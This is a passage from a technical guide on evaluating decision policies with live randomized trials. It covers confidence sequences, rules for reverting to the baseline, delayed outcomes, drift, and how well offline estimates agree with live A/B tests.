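Detecting a gain of 0.04 would take about 1,900 decisions per group, and a gain of 0.02 about 7,700. At 1,000 decisions a month, filling two groups of 475 would take more than nine months if the trial used 10% of decisions and less than two months if it used half. The faster trial exposes more people at once, but the same number in total. If "always B" were ten points worse than the baseline, either trial would result in about 48 fewer successes, compared with 100 fewer a month after full deployment.

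When the log covers some contexts well, the team can concentrate the trial on the others. Tran-The and colleagues use logged estimates for well-recorded actions and collect new outcomes only for the rest. In the log with barred contexts, the team could give B to 100 randomly chosen cases from those contexts. If 60 succeeded, the lower bound on the gain of "always B" would be about 0.060, above the restricted candidate's 0.046, with no smoothness assumption. However, any error in the logged estimates would remain. In Tran-The and colleagues' theorem, the possible loss from such errors grows with every decision that relies on the log. The 100 cases also would not correct confounding in the other contexts.

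### Checking results as they arrive

People will look at a live trial before it ends, but an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a single look, at a time chosen in advance. If a team checks a two-sided 5% test ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate rises to about 19%. With unlimited checking, a false alarm will eventually occur.

A confidence sequence avoids this. It gives an interval from Lₜ to Uₜ after each new record t, and the intervals must all be correct together. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) defines it for an unknown value V as

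> Pr( Lₜ ≤ V ≤ Uₜ for every t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − α

With a confidence sequence, the team can check the results after every decision and stop whenever it likes. A common version that uses the normal approximation is about 1.7 times as wide as an ordinary one-sided 95% bound at the sample size it is tuned for. A trial designed around it might therefore need up to about 1,000 decisions per group instead of 475, though it can end much earlier if the gain is larger than expected.

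Some versions do not need the normal approximation. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) gave valid coverage at any sample size for single decisions, but did not settle how wide the intervals would be in theory. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) extended the idea to policies whose value changes over time and to data from systems that adapt as they learn. This suits a staged release, in which the candidate's share might rise from 5% to 20% and then 50%. The software has to store the probability that applied to each decision, because pooling the stages without those probabilities would confuse a change in the share with an effect of the candidate.

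### When to revert

The team should fix its rule for going back to the baseline before the release begins. Reverting by mistake costs only the gain that the candidate would have brought, so it does not need the same strength of evidence as deploying. Suppose the team makes one check after 200 decisions per group:

| Rule for reverting | Reverts if the candidate is 10 points worse | Reverts if it is 8 points better |
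|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain is below −0.05 | 84% | 0.4% |
| Upper 95% bound on the gain is below zero | 64% | 0.05% |

The first rule catches more harmful candidates and rarely removes a good one. Repeated checks would raise both percentages, so the team should calculate them for its planned schedule. If a single failure could be very serious, a limit on the number of such failures is better than any rule based on averages.

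Delayed outcomes make every rule slower. If results take three months and the team deploys the candidate everywhere at once, the candidate will have made 3,000 decisions before the first result arrives. In a staged release, the team should therefore wait for the results of one stage before starting the next.

Delayed outcomes can also bias the comparison. Suppose A and B both eventually succeed in half of cases, but B's successes appear within a week and A's take up to a month. After a week, B will look better. The team can avoid this by scoring every case at the same age, such as 30 days after the decision, and excluding younger cases from both groups. A faster substitute outcome, such as a customer's first reply, helps only if the candidate changes the final outcome whenever it changes the substitute.

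### What a passed trial leaves open

A trial measures the candidate's performance only while the trial runs. In the log with a steady decline, B succeeded in 67% of cases on average over the first three months, so a trial then would have measured a gain of about 0.14, and the candidate would have passed easily. By month 12, "always B" was worse than the baseline. A confidence sequence for the average since the start would be slow to show the decline, because the good early months stay in the average. To detect a decline, the team should test recent periods separately and divide α among them.

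This requires keeping a comparison group on the baseline after full release. If 5% of decisions stay with the baseline, the group grows by 50 cases a month, and the service needs just over three months of data to detect a loss of 0.10 with 80% power. Without this group, the team can see that the success rate has fallen but not whether it would also have fallen under the baseline.

A small trial can also miss changes that the candidate itself causes. In the earlier example where customers tire of B, full deployment lowers B's success rate by ten points a month, and a smaller share lowers it proportionally less. With 5% of decisions in the candidate group, B's overall share rises from 20% to 24%, so its success rate falls by only 2.4 points a month. If fatigue depends on what each person receives, the team can detect it by randomizing customers instead of single decisions and following them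 for several months. If it depends on the whole service, as with a queue, the team would need to compare sites or periods with different shares of B.

### Offline estimates compared with live tests

Companies have published several comparisons of estimates from logs with results from live randomized tests. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) describes a team that trained a model on two thirds of a dataset from autumn 2013 and used the rest for offline evaluation. The team chose the model's settings by their estimated effect on the target metric, because more accurate predictions do not necessarily improve that metric. The selected model then did significantly better than the existing system in a two-week live test.

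*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) compared several estimators at the advertising company Criteo by how well their results correlated with business metrics from live tests. It found that the usual capped and self-normalized weights balanced bias and variance poorly for personalized product recommendations, and it proposed an estimator that models the bias from capping instead of assuming the worst case. Modeling the bias may improve the estimate, but it gives up the guarantee that makes a capped lower bound valid.

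In *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, Egg (2025) reports a strong correlation between offline estimates and live tests at a payment processor, using a dataset on the order of a million transactions. The projected benefit was 9 to 54 million additional transactions over six months. That range may be enough to decide which systems to test, but its upper end is six times its lower end, so it is a rough guide to the size of the gain.

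A high correlation between offline estimates and live results is also weak evidence for a certificate. If every offline estimate were 0.05 too high, the correlation could be perfect, and the team would still certify candidates up to 0.05 worse than the baseline. Candidates with poor offline estimates seldom reach a live test, so the team learns little from these comparisons about good policies that the method rejected.

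A more relevant record would list the lower bound that the team computed before each live test and count how often the true gain fell below it. Twenty tests without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 5% would take 59 tests without a failure, and more if the live tests were too small to measure each gain precisely.
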